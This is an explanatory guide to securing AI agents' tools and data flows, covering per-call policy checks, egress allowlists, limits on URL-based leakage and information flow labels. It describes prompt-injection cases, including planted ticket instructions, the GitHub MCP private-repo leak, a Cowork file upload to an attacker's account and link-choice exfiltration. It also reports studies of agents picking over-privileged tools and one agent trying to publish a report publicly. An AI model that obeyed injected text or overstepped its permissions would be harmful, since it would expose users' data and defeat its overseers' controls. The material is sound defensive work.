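Guidance on tokens in general is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those that programs use to call other services (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The guidelines are for US government agencies and their cloud providers, but a private company can apply the same measures to its agents' tokens now.

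## Limiting tools and their arguments to the task

Suppose the invented company gives its assistant short-lived tokens that identify both the assistant and the account manager. When the assistant sends an email, the mail service can confirm that the token is valid and covers sending email, but it cannot check whether this message, with this address and attachment, is part of the job the account manager requested.

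### What permission to send email leaves open

In each tool call, the agent fills in values called arguments, such as an email's recipients, text and attachments. A token's scopes usually limit the kind of action but not the arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, without knowing the intended amount or recipient, so the user has to allow every transfer or abandon the task.

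Finer scopes help only a little. An agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 limit. Some amounts, such as a quarter of a bank balance, are unknown when the user grants permission. Rich Authorization Requests can specify an exact recipient and amount, but Sharma and colleagues object that the user would then have to approve every call separately.

The same gap exists for email. With a general permission to send, the assistant could email any address any number of times and attach any document it can read.

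### Five levels at which to narrow access

A company can narrow an agent's privileges at five levels, which Surapani and colleagues distinguish. For the question about the late delivery, the limits might look like this:

| Level | Limit for this task | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools shown to the model | Search, file reading and email, but no ticket replies | Any use of those tools |
| Calls allowed | One email, once the account manager has chosen a customer | Who receives that email |
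| Arguments | Only that customer's contacts as recipients | The text of the message |
| Data returned | Delivery dates and status, without prices or bank details | Misuse of the data that the assistant does receive |
| Authority passed to other agents | A reporting agent can read the order folder but cannot send email | Errors in its report |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these, but it is too coarse to use alone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense that has a model choose the tools needed for a task and removes the rest. The defense ignored the tools' arguments, so it could only remove a tool entirely, which made some tasks fail, or leave it fully usable, which let some attacks succeed.

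Fixing the order of the tool calls also leaves their arguments open to attack. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attacked CaMeL, an agent design that plans its tool calls from the user's request alone. A homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text to the message that supplied a different ID. The agent made the calls it had planned, but with that ID, and gave the attacker access to the house.

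### An email policy for the delivery question

A policy check is a decision by ordinary software, outside the model, on whether a tool call may proceed. The invented company's check for email could use this policy:

```
Applies to:  send_email, for the current task only
Allow if:    every To, Cc and Bcc address is a contact
             in the chosen customer's record
        and  there is at most one attachment, from that
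             customer's "Customer copies" folder
        and  the assistant has sent no email in this task
Otherwise:   refuse, record the call, and return the reason
```

An administrator writes this once. For each task, the software fills in the customer that the account manager picked from a list. If the customer has three contacts and the folder holds four files, the assistant can choose from seven groups of recipients and five attachment options (one of the four files or none), which makes 35 combinations, not counting the wording of the message.

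Here are two calls that the assistant might make before it has sent anything:

| Check | Reply to the customer | Reply with an added recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The customer's purchasing manager, who is in the record | The purchasing manager, and a Bcc address from a support ticket |
| Attachment | The delivery note, from "Customer copies" | The same delivery note |
| Emails already sent | None | None |
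| Decision | Allow | Refuse, because the Bcc address is not in the record |

The second call copies an outside address, following an instruction someone had put in the ticket. A check of only the "To" field would have let the message through. After the refusal, the assistant can remove the extra address and try again. Once the assistant has sent an acceptable message, the policy refuses any further email in that task.

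The list of contacts needs protection as well. If the assistant can edit customer records, an injected instruction could make it add the attacker's address as a contact and then send the email. The assistant should not have permission to change the data that its policy relies on.

The policy does not examine the body of the message, so if the assistant had read the memo on the warehouse closure, it could still mention the closure to the purchasing manager. The limit of 25 documents for this task keeps the assistant from reading the memo. Another kind of rule can take into account what an agent has already read.

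### Why the check runs outside the model and at every call

Software that compares an address with a list gives the same answer however persuasive the ticket is. If the company instead put the same policy in the assistant's instructions, the model would have to apply it while reading text from people who want it to break the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy correctly.

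As with temporary permissions, one check at the start of the task would not be enough. At that point the assistant has not yet filled in the arguments, and because it may send only one email, its permission to send will run out after the first. Surapani and colleagues therefore decide whether to allow each tool call when the assistant makes it, instead of granting broad permission at the start.

Repeated checks don't have to slow the agent down noticeably. Policy checks added an average of 3 milliseconds in one set of tests by Ji and colleagues and 6 milliseconds in another.

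The check works only if every tool call passes through it. Developers can place Progent between an agent and its connectors without changing the agent, but there it cannot control the agent's built-in tools. Controlling those tools requires adding a few lines of code to the agent. A company that adds a check to its email connector should make sure the agent has no built-in way to send the same data.

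### How often agents choose a tool with too much power

Agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need, even when no attacker is involved. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three that had broader access or bypassed safeguards, and any of the six could complete the task. One task was to change an employee's manager in the staff records. The ordinary tools used the normal HR process, while one of the powerful tools wrote directly to the employee database.

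The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and the second call succeeded. The powerful tools worked on the first call. An agent had up to five turns, and the study counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

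Failed calls caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. At the invented company, an agent with an administrator tool might behave well in testing and then start using that tool the first time the ticket system goes down.

The scenarios were simulations that always offered a powerful alternative, so the percentages are not estimates of how often this happens at a real company. They still show why a company should not give an agent a powerful tool as a backup for an ordinary one.

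### What prompting, labels and training changed

Yang and colleagues also tried telling agents to use the fewest permissions necessary and to retry at the same level before using a more powerful tool. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as calls failed.

A follow-up in October 2026 measured the same instruction on eight models and added another aid. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled every tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of scenarios in which five of the models used a powerful tool:

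| Model | Too early, default prompt | Too early, with the instruction | Too early, with instruction and labels | At any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

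The last column is more useful to a company. Kimi K2.5 almost entirely stopped using powerful tools prematurely, but in 57% of scenarios it still used one eventually, usually after trying all three ordinary tools. Those uses were also unnecessary, because any ordinary tool would have worked on a second call.

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Combining them with the instruction raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, did not help any model. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually cautious enough to stop and report the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

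General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained to refuse harmful requests. The training made both much better at refusing, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of completing tasks with ordinary tools, then rewarded them for doing the same in simulations. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change on tests of general ability. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Most companies also cannot retrain the models they use.

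Better instructions and labels take little effort, so a company may as well use them. But they only influence which of its available tools an agent chooses, so the company still needs a policy check to block wrong choices.

### Rules written by developers and administrators

Someone has to write the policies, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that an error in a policy can create a vulnerability or stop the agent from working.

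Surapani and colleagues cite work on a system called AgentBound, in which Bühler and colleagues found that the servers behind MCP connectors often run with broad access to the computer hosting them, and proposed written access policies for these servers. A connector's developer knows best what each tool does, but the developer of an email connector cannot know which customers the invented company's assistant should write to.

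Progent originally relied more on rules written by hand, an approach that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes as error-prone. In the current version, a model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as when the call names a particular recipient. Ordinary software then checks every call, applies prohibitions first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

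Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that include injected text meant to redirect the agent. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones. Rules written by hand reduced the rate to zero.

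Companies can add fixed rules to Progent that apply to every task. If a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, Progent does not check the task's policy, so a fixed rule allowing the assistant to read any file would cancel the limit of 25 documents. Fixed rules are safer as prohibitions, because a task's policy cannot override a prohibition.

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, suits an administrator who wants a few rules for many tools. The administrator labels each tool by what it does and how sensitive it is, and the rules refer to those labels. With four rules, SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, while 39.1% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent.

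The researchers measured wrongful refusals on a different benchmark, API-Bank. This matters because one of the rules blocks important changes and messages once an agent has read unverified material from outside. If the invented company labelled its mail tool as unverified, the assistant could read a customer's complaint but not answer it. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly refused none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% (only two tasks) of those that needed more.

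SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers. If a connector gained a new tool and nobody labelled it, the assistant could use that tool freely, whereas Progent would block it.

### Rules that software works out from the request

PAuth, the system by Sharma and colleagues, aims to allow only the exact calls that a request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to check their balance at one bank and pay a quarter of that amount from an account at a second bank. Each bank's server works out the call it should receive. The first bank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot change the figure. If the balance is $400, the second bank accepts a payment of $100 but stops one of $101 and asks the user.

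The researchers tried 634 calls that went beyond the user's request, for example by changing an amount or recipient, and PAuth stopped them all. Of 100 legitimate tasks, 71 ran without interruption and PAuth referred the other 29 to the user. After the researchers reworded the unclear requests, such as one to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" without specifying which ones, all 100 ran without interruption.

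The account manager's request would probably cause an interruption too, because no server can work out the text of an explanation in advance. PAuth is also hard to adopt because every service has to run it and use a model to interpret the request. That costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each service.

Other systems control which tools an agent can see. According to Parkinson and colleagues, AgenTRIM restricts them at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorized its use. For example, the email tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

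In tests with seven models, injected text caused 25% of attempts to end in a risky call under a similar filter that ignored risk, and none with the gate. The 25% rate was the same for every model because the researchers had built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. The experiment confirms that an agent cannot call a tool that the software has removed, but it provides little evidence about how agents behave in real work.

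At its default setting, the gate did not block any tool that a task needed, but a lower setting caused half of the tasks that needed a risky tool to fail. The gate does not check arguments, so once the email tool is available, the agent can enter a different recipient. The protection fails completely if an incoming email can mark its own sender as confirmed.

| System | Who sets the rules | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Wrongful refusals |
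|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model drafts them for each task, and people can add fixed rules | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | About the same as without it | No separate figure |
| SEAgent | An administrator labels tools and writes general rules | 39.1% to 0% on AgentDojo | 68% to 75% on API-Bank, against 63% to 79% without it | 0% to 5.1% on API-Bank |
| PAuth | Each service derives them from the request | 0 of 634 improper calls | All 100 reworded tasks ran without interruption | 29 of 100 tasks with original wording needed the user |
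| Risk-aware causal gating | People label tools, and software decides when to show them | 25% to 0%, compared with a similar filter | All tasks that needed a risky tool | None at the default setting, 50% at a lower one |

Each system's own developers reported these results, and only the first two rows use the same attack test. Progent has the most useful evidence for the invented company because its developers measured both attacks and completed tasks on the same benchmark. Its approach also fits the email policy because it combines an administrator's fixed prohibitions with narrower limits for each task.

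### Extending permissions during a task

One objection to all these limits is that nobody may be able to list the steps a task will need, even after the user has stated it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can tell that it will need to read other messages and post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service.

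Some developers avoid the problem by making their agents less flexible. Of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight limited which tools their agents could use or how they could use them, and nine controlled access to data and tools. One had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

Another option is to clear the agent's context whenever the user gives it a new task, then work out new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but point out that the agent loses what it has learned. Clearing the context would work well when the account manager moves to a different customer, but poorly for a follow-up question about the same delivery.

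Progent instead lets permissions change during a task, and treats reductions and extensions differently. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set under a proposed policy, the change takes effect automatically only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. Any other change needs approval, which the company can assign to a person or to automatic rules.

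For the late delivery, it could work like this:

1. The first policy lets the assistant read the customer's order folder and email any of the three contacts.
2. The order identifies the purchasing manager as the person responsible. The software removes the other two contacts automatically.
3. The assistant asks for the folder with the carrier's report. This would extend the policy, so the account manager has to agree, and does.
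4. A ticket contains an instruction to copy an outside address. If the model proposes adding that address, the software asks again, and the account manager can refuse.

On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed policy changes were extensions. With the initial policy left unchanged, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Allowing changes and automatically approving every extension lowered this to 1.0%, probably because the automatic reductions removed permissions that attackers could have used. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every extension, no attack succeeded.

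These results address much of the objection, because a request often contains enough information for a useful first policy. But the benchmark tasks are short. An agent that works on a fault all day would probably need more extensions, and its user might start approving them without reading them.

The solver can detect an extension but cannot determine whether the task needs it. The model proposing the change may also have read the attacker's text, so Surapani and colleagues consider it circular to let a model draft the policy meant to restrain it. The company should therefore set an outer limit that nobody can extend during a task. Even if the account manager approves a bad request, the assistant should be able to read only the 5,000 documents that both the account manager and the assistant's role are allowed to open.

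## Restricting where data can be sent

The invented company now checks the recipients of every email its assistant sends. Its other outgoing channels need limits too.

### Outgoing channels and their controls

The first five channels in this table send data directly. The other five send it as a side effect of doing something else.

| Channel | Control | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Allow only recipients in the chosen customer's record | The agent cannot write to a new contact until somebody adds them |
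| Chat | Allow only approved channels without outside guests | Employees have to pass answers on to partners themselves |
| File sharing | Allow sharing with named colleagues and block open links | Customers wait for an employee to share a file |
| Ticket replies | Reply only to the person who opened the ticket | The agent cannot bring in a carrier or supplier |
| Code pushes | Allow only the company's private code repositories | A person has to publish open-source code |
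| Web addresses | Open only addresses that the user or a search supplied | The agent cannot follow links from page to page |
| Remotely loaded images | Block images from outside the company | Some answers lack pictures or charts |
| Link previews | Turn them off for the agent's messages | Readers see a bare link |
| Search queries | Block web searches for requests with sensitive data | Answers may be less current |
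| Connectors that forward requests | Turn off tools that call unapproved outside services | Some features stop working, such as a vendor's AI search |

Images are risky because the user's browser loads them without a click, from whatever address the model wrote. SearchLeak used an image this way, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

Chat programs open a similar channel when they fetch a page to preview a link, so an agent that posts a link can leak data before anyone clicks it. Willison (2024) notes that programs posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. PromptArmor points out that chat companies and agent developers both have to make such settings available.

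Some disclosures are necessary for the service to work. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London, which the search site needs to know. For cases like this, OpenAI has built a check that looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the check either shows the user what the agent would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. It also covers searches by ChatGPT's research agent.

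### Isolating the agent and listing approved sites

An allowlist names the only destinations that a program may contact. It works only if the program has no other way to reach the network, so a company has to isolate the agent first:

1. **Cut off the network.** Run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code, its coding agent.
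2. **Add a single way out.** A proxy is a program that receives outgoing requests and decides whether to forward them. infrashift's *Egress Filtering for AI Agents* uses firewall rules to redirect all web traffic to the proxy, so programs cannot bypass it by ignoring their settings.
3. **Block other traffic.** The redirect covers only ordinary web requests. Looking up a site's name also sends that name out of the network, and the name can contain confidential text. The proxy should therefore look up names itself, and only for approved sites.
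4. **List the exact sites the task needs.** An entry can cover more than it seems to. The filter in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* automatically includes every subdomain of an approved site. Its documentation also warns that letters from other alphabets can make a hostile address look like an approved one.
5. **Check redirects.** An approved site may forward a request to a different site, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the proxy has to check each new address.
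6. **Limit each credential to its own sites.** Anthropic's *Network requirements* describes credentials that each have a list of allowed websites. A credential for the ticket system should work only there.
7. **Test the result.** From inside the sandbox, request a site that is not on the list, and confirm that the request fails and appears in the log.

The invented company's assistant needs four entries on its list of allowed destinations, for its model, files, mail and tickets. A research agent that reads the open web needs far more. OpenAI warns that a strict list produces frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

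A test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a network limit is useful even with a well-trained model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Its defenses rely on what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. An allowlist would have blocked the transfer no matter who asked for it.

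Isolation can also save users work, as Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often once it ran in the sandbox. But isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work (a different product from Microsoft's Cowork), runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

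Anthropic later moved connectors that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine, partly because updates to the virtual machine broke them. An allowlist that covers only the virtual machine does not restrict these connectors, so a company that uses them has to approve each one as it would any other program.

### When outsiders have accounts on an approved site

In January 2026, PromptArmor found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork through an approved site (Willison, 2026). Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

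Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a site lets the agent do anything that anyone can do there. It had previously thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. To fix the flaw, it added a second proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

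The same problem can arise on any service where both the company and an attacker can open accounts, such as file storage or a code host. The sample allowlist from infrashift includes all of GitHub, so an agent restricted to that list could still push code to a stranger's repository if it had a credential that worked there. In the PixelLeak case, agents published internal images on GitHub, a site most software companies would have approved.

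A code push therefore needs a check on the repository as well as the site. The invented company could let its developers' agent push only to private repositories in its own GitHub organization. An ownership check on every upload would have caught most of the PixelLeak cases, because the images went to repositories under employees' own usernames. The rule must also cover creating repositories, and the agent should not be able to make a private repository public.

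Claude Code now checks whether the target of a push or a proposed code change is public, private or trusted, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one internal case, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's automatic review blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

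A model does that review, so it can make mistakes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The review missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, including whether each repository was public. The invented company should use ordinary software to check a repository's owner and visibility, because software can look up both exactly. A model could then judge whether the code is suitable for the repository.

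### Letting an agent open only known addresses

An agent that reads the open web cannot be limited to a short list of sites, but a company can still stop it from opening addresses it wrote itself. Under Anthropic's rule, as Willison (2026) summarizes it, Claude may open an address only if the user typed it or a web search returned it. If an attacker injects an instruction to add a customer's name to the end of the attacker's web address, ordinary software blocks the new address because it came from neither source.

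This rule had a gap until July 2026 because Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul found the gap and built a site where the agent's choice of links revealed information piece by piece. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer without the agent writing a web address of its own. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports the fix.

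A company that builds its own agent should check which sources of addresses count as safe. According to Anthropic's developer documentation from before the repair, an agent could also open addresses found in the results of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools reads support tickets, the agent is allowed to open any address that a stranger puts in a ticket.

OpenAI instead keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled without access to users' conversations, and lets ChatGPT automatically open any address in it. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's data. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. The index should let ChatGPT follow many ordinary links that Anthropic's repaired rule would block, but an attacker could prepare pages in advance and wait for the index to include them.

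Embrace The Red's security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls OpenAI's rule a significant improvement but notes that the agent's choice among indexed pages can still reveal a little information. It suggests either blocking repeat requests for the same address within a session or saving a copy of each page to use on later visits. It also warns that some development teams may not apply the rule; OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

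### How much a choice of address can reveal

If an attacker can see which of *k* addresses an agent opens, each request conveys at most log₂(*k*) bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Over *n* requests, the limit is

**n × log₂(k) bits**

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies the same reasoning to repeated questions, where the total leak cannot exceed the number of turns times the most one turn can reveal.

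With 64 addresses, each request conveys up to 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. Twenty requests therefore allow 120 bits:

| Requests | Most that 64 addresses can convey | What that could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 bits | One letter or digit |
| 3 | 18 bits | Most of a six-digit security code, leaving about four possibilities |
| 10 | 60 bits | Three six-digit codes |
| 20 | 120 bits | Six six-digit codes, or all but 8 bits of a 128-bit encryption key |

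An address rule greatly reduces how much data each request can carry. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If an agent could freely choose each character from 64 possibilities, a single request could carry up to 1,500 bits.

Reducing the number of requests helps more than reducing the number of addresses. Halving the requests from 20 to 10 lowers the limit from 120 bits to 60, while halving the addresses from 64 to 32 lowers it only to 100. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a maximum number of requests but, according to the same documentation, had no default, so the setting protects only developers who use it.

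The company should set a daily limit as well as a limit for each task. If the agent handles 50 tasks a day with 20 requests each, an attacker who can influence all of them could receive up to 6,000 bits a day.

Request limits protect long documents well. If each request can leak only one character, leaking a 3,000-character memo would take 3,000 requests. The limits do little to protect short secrets, because a single request can reveal whether the company plans to close a warehouse. An agent that can read such secrets should have no access to the open web.

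Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested this in practice by placing links to a test site on pages that agents read, then working out what users had asked from which ones the agents opened. They identified the agent's choice correctly 93.8% of the time with four options, but 50% of the time with 16. Real leaks will therefore often stay below the mathematical limit. The formula leaves out the timing of requests, which can also carry information, but timing was the least accurate of the six signals they tested.

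The researchers narrowed the subject over about six or seven rounds per question and recovered the main concepts in 500 questions with an average score of 0.89 out of 1. The score combines how many of the concepts they found with how many of their guesses were right, and excludes the 6% of attempts that produced no usable trail. Four existing defenses lowered the score by at most 0.03. One of them filtered the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools, but the requests contained no sensitive text to find.

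Liang and colleagues reduced the score to 0.39 by having the agent fetch the same set of pages regardless of the user's private information, then choose among the saved copies. Its requests no longer revealed to the website which page the agent needed. However, the agent downloads unnecessary pages and may miss useful ones outside the set.

The secret information in this test was the users' questions, so the result also applies to the invented company's separate web agent. That agent cannot open company files, but it receives confidential information when an employee asks it about the cost of ending a warehouse lease early.

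### What inspection of outgoing content catches

A DLP rule for outgoing messages works best on data with a fixed format, such as card, passport or social security numbers. Card numbers end in a check digit, which lets software rule out nine in ten random numbers of the same length. A company can add its own patterns, such as the format of its contract numbers.

At the invented company, a pattern rule would give these results:

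| What the assistant sends | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| A customer's card number | Yes |
| The same number written out in words | Probably not |
| The same number in an encoded form | Only if the software decodes it first |
| A screenshot of the salary list | Only if the software reads text in images |
| A sentence explaining that the warehouse is about to close | No, because it has no fixed format |

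The last row matters most for leaks that don't involve an attacker, because agents routinely summarize and reword what they read. A rule that blocks messages containing "closure" would miss "shutting down" and would also block harmless messages about road closures. Attackers have more ways to evade such rules, including hiding text in invisible characters.

Software can decode common encodings and read text in images, but nobody can list every encoding in advance. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) therefore describes a monitor that marks sensitive values when they reach the agent and looks for them in outgoing text and media, but also tracks how much information could be leaving. This tracking limits how much can leak through encodings the monitor does not recognize. Such a limit suits web requests better than email, because an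 ordinary 1,000-character reply can carry far more than 120 bits.

Inspection also has to cover requests that the user never sees. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes tests of an agent that automatically opened web addresses to preview them. The user asked only for a summary of a page, and the visible answer looked harmless, but the agent's requests carried private data to the attacker. Checking only the final answer can therefore miss a leak. The tests used a small open-weight model with sensitive data placed directly in its context, so they are weak evidence of how often stronger agents would leak data.

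Microsoft offers a DLP rule for the web searches that Copilot makes while answering, which can send data out indirectly. Microsoft says that if a prompt contains a chosen type of sensitive data, such as a passport number, Copilot does not search the web but can still answer from the company's own data. A stricter version of the rule blocks the answer too. Microsoft says the web-search rule also covers agents a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

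Microsoft (2026) scheduled the rollout for March to June, and administrators have to update their policies to use the rule. Microsoft says its default policy for detecting sensitive data in prompts starts in simulation mode. An administrator who sees it in the policy list could easily assume that it is already blocking data.

Like Copilot's other prompt checks, the web-search rule covers only text that users type, so it would miss a confidential detail that Copilot took from a file and put in a search query. This kind of check would work better for the invented company's web agent, because employees' prompts are the only company data that agent receives. The check could block a prompt containing a passport number, but it would not catch the question about ending the lease.

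## Tracking data from source to destination

A pattern rule cannot stop the invented company's assistant from telling a customer about the warehouse closure. Software could stop it by tracking the information from the file the assistant reads, through whatever the assistant writes, to the message it tries to send.

### Two permitted steps that make a leak

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official MCP connector. The user in the demonstration had one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue in a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. When the user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it followed the planted instructions, read the private repositories, and put what it found in a proposed code change on the public one. Anyone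 could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary, and a plan to move to South America.

Fixed permissions could not prevent this without interfering with ordinary work, because the user needed the agent both to read private code and to propose changes to public code. The harm came when the agent put data from the private code into a public proposal. Invariant Labs adds that the connector's code was not faulty, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it.

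In August 2025, GitHub's connector began scanning for passwords and tokens in tool calls that involve public code repositories (GitHub, 2025). This is only a partial safeguard, because the scan would miss other sensitive data, such as a salary.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, suggests letting an agent use only one code repository per session. Ordinary software can enforce this by comparing the repository names in successive tool calls. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but it would also stop the agent used by the invented company's developers from copying a fix between two private repositories that the same people can read. A more precise rule has to depend on who may read the data and who can see the destination.

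### Labels that travel with the data

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access controls checked each use of a file but ignored the paths that information could take afterwards. Information flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where it, and anything derived from it, may go. It needs a set of labels, a rule for combining them (⊕), and a rule for which labels may flow to which (→). If someone combines data labelled A and B and sends the result to a destination labelled C, the software must confirm that

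**A ⊕ B → C**

Denning showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the labels form a lattice. Any two labels therefore have a single least strict label that is at least as strict as both, and combined data receives that label. The lattice also lets software check each step separately, because a sequence of permitted steps cannot produce a forbidden flow.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label:

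- A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result.
- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is.

For a summary of a memo and a ticket, the combining rule and the condition for release are:

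**Readers(summary) = Readers(memo) ∩ Readers(ticket)**

**Recipients ⊆ Readers(summary)**

Suppose the invented company's operations director asks the assistant why the March delivery was late and tells it to write to the customer. The director is one of the eight people allowed to read the memo on the warehouse closure.

| Step | Who may read the data | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Director's request | Everyone | Trusted |
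| Closure memo | The eight people | Trusted |
| Customer's ticket | All staff and the customer's purchasing manager | Untrusted |
| Summary of the memo and the ticket | The eight people | Untrusted |
| Attempt to email the summary to the purchasing manager | Refused, because the manager is not one of the eight | Untrusted |

The software blocks the email without examining its wording, so it would still block an email that described the closure as "a change in our logistics". If an instruction in the ticket made the assistant add an outside address, the software would block that for the same reason. The check would also have stopped the GitHub leak, because anyone can see a change proposed to a public code repository.

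The lists of readers can come from existing file permissions. If the memo were still open to all staff by mistake, its label would include all staff but not the customer, and the software would still refuse to send the email. The company's delivery records are also internal, so the assistant could not tell the customer anything from them. To allow a useful reply, the company has to list the purchasing manager as a permitted reader of the delivery dates and status.

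Costa and colleagues also use the integrity label in a rule that lets an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. If email had to satisfy both rules, the assistant could never answer a ticket after reading it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore let an agent send data if doing so satisfies either rule. They assume that the user intended the message if only trusted text influenced the agent.

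That assumption is reasonable for stopping attackers, but it does not account for the agent's own mistakes. If the assistant had read only the memo, which staff wrote, and then mentioned the closure to the customer, the email would satisfy the integrity rule and go out. A company that wants to prevent accidental leaks should check the recipients against the permitted readers every time.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

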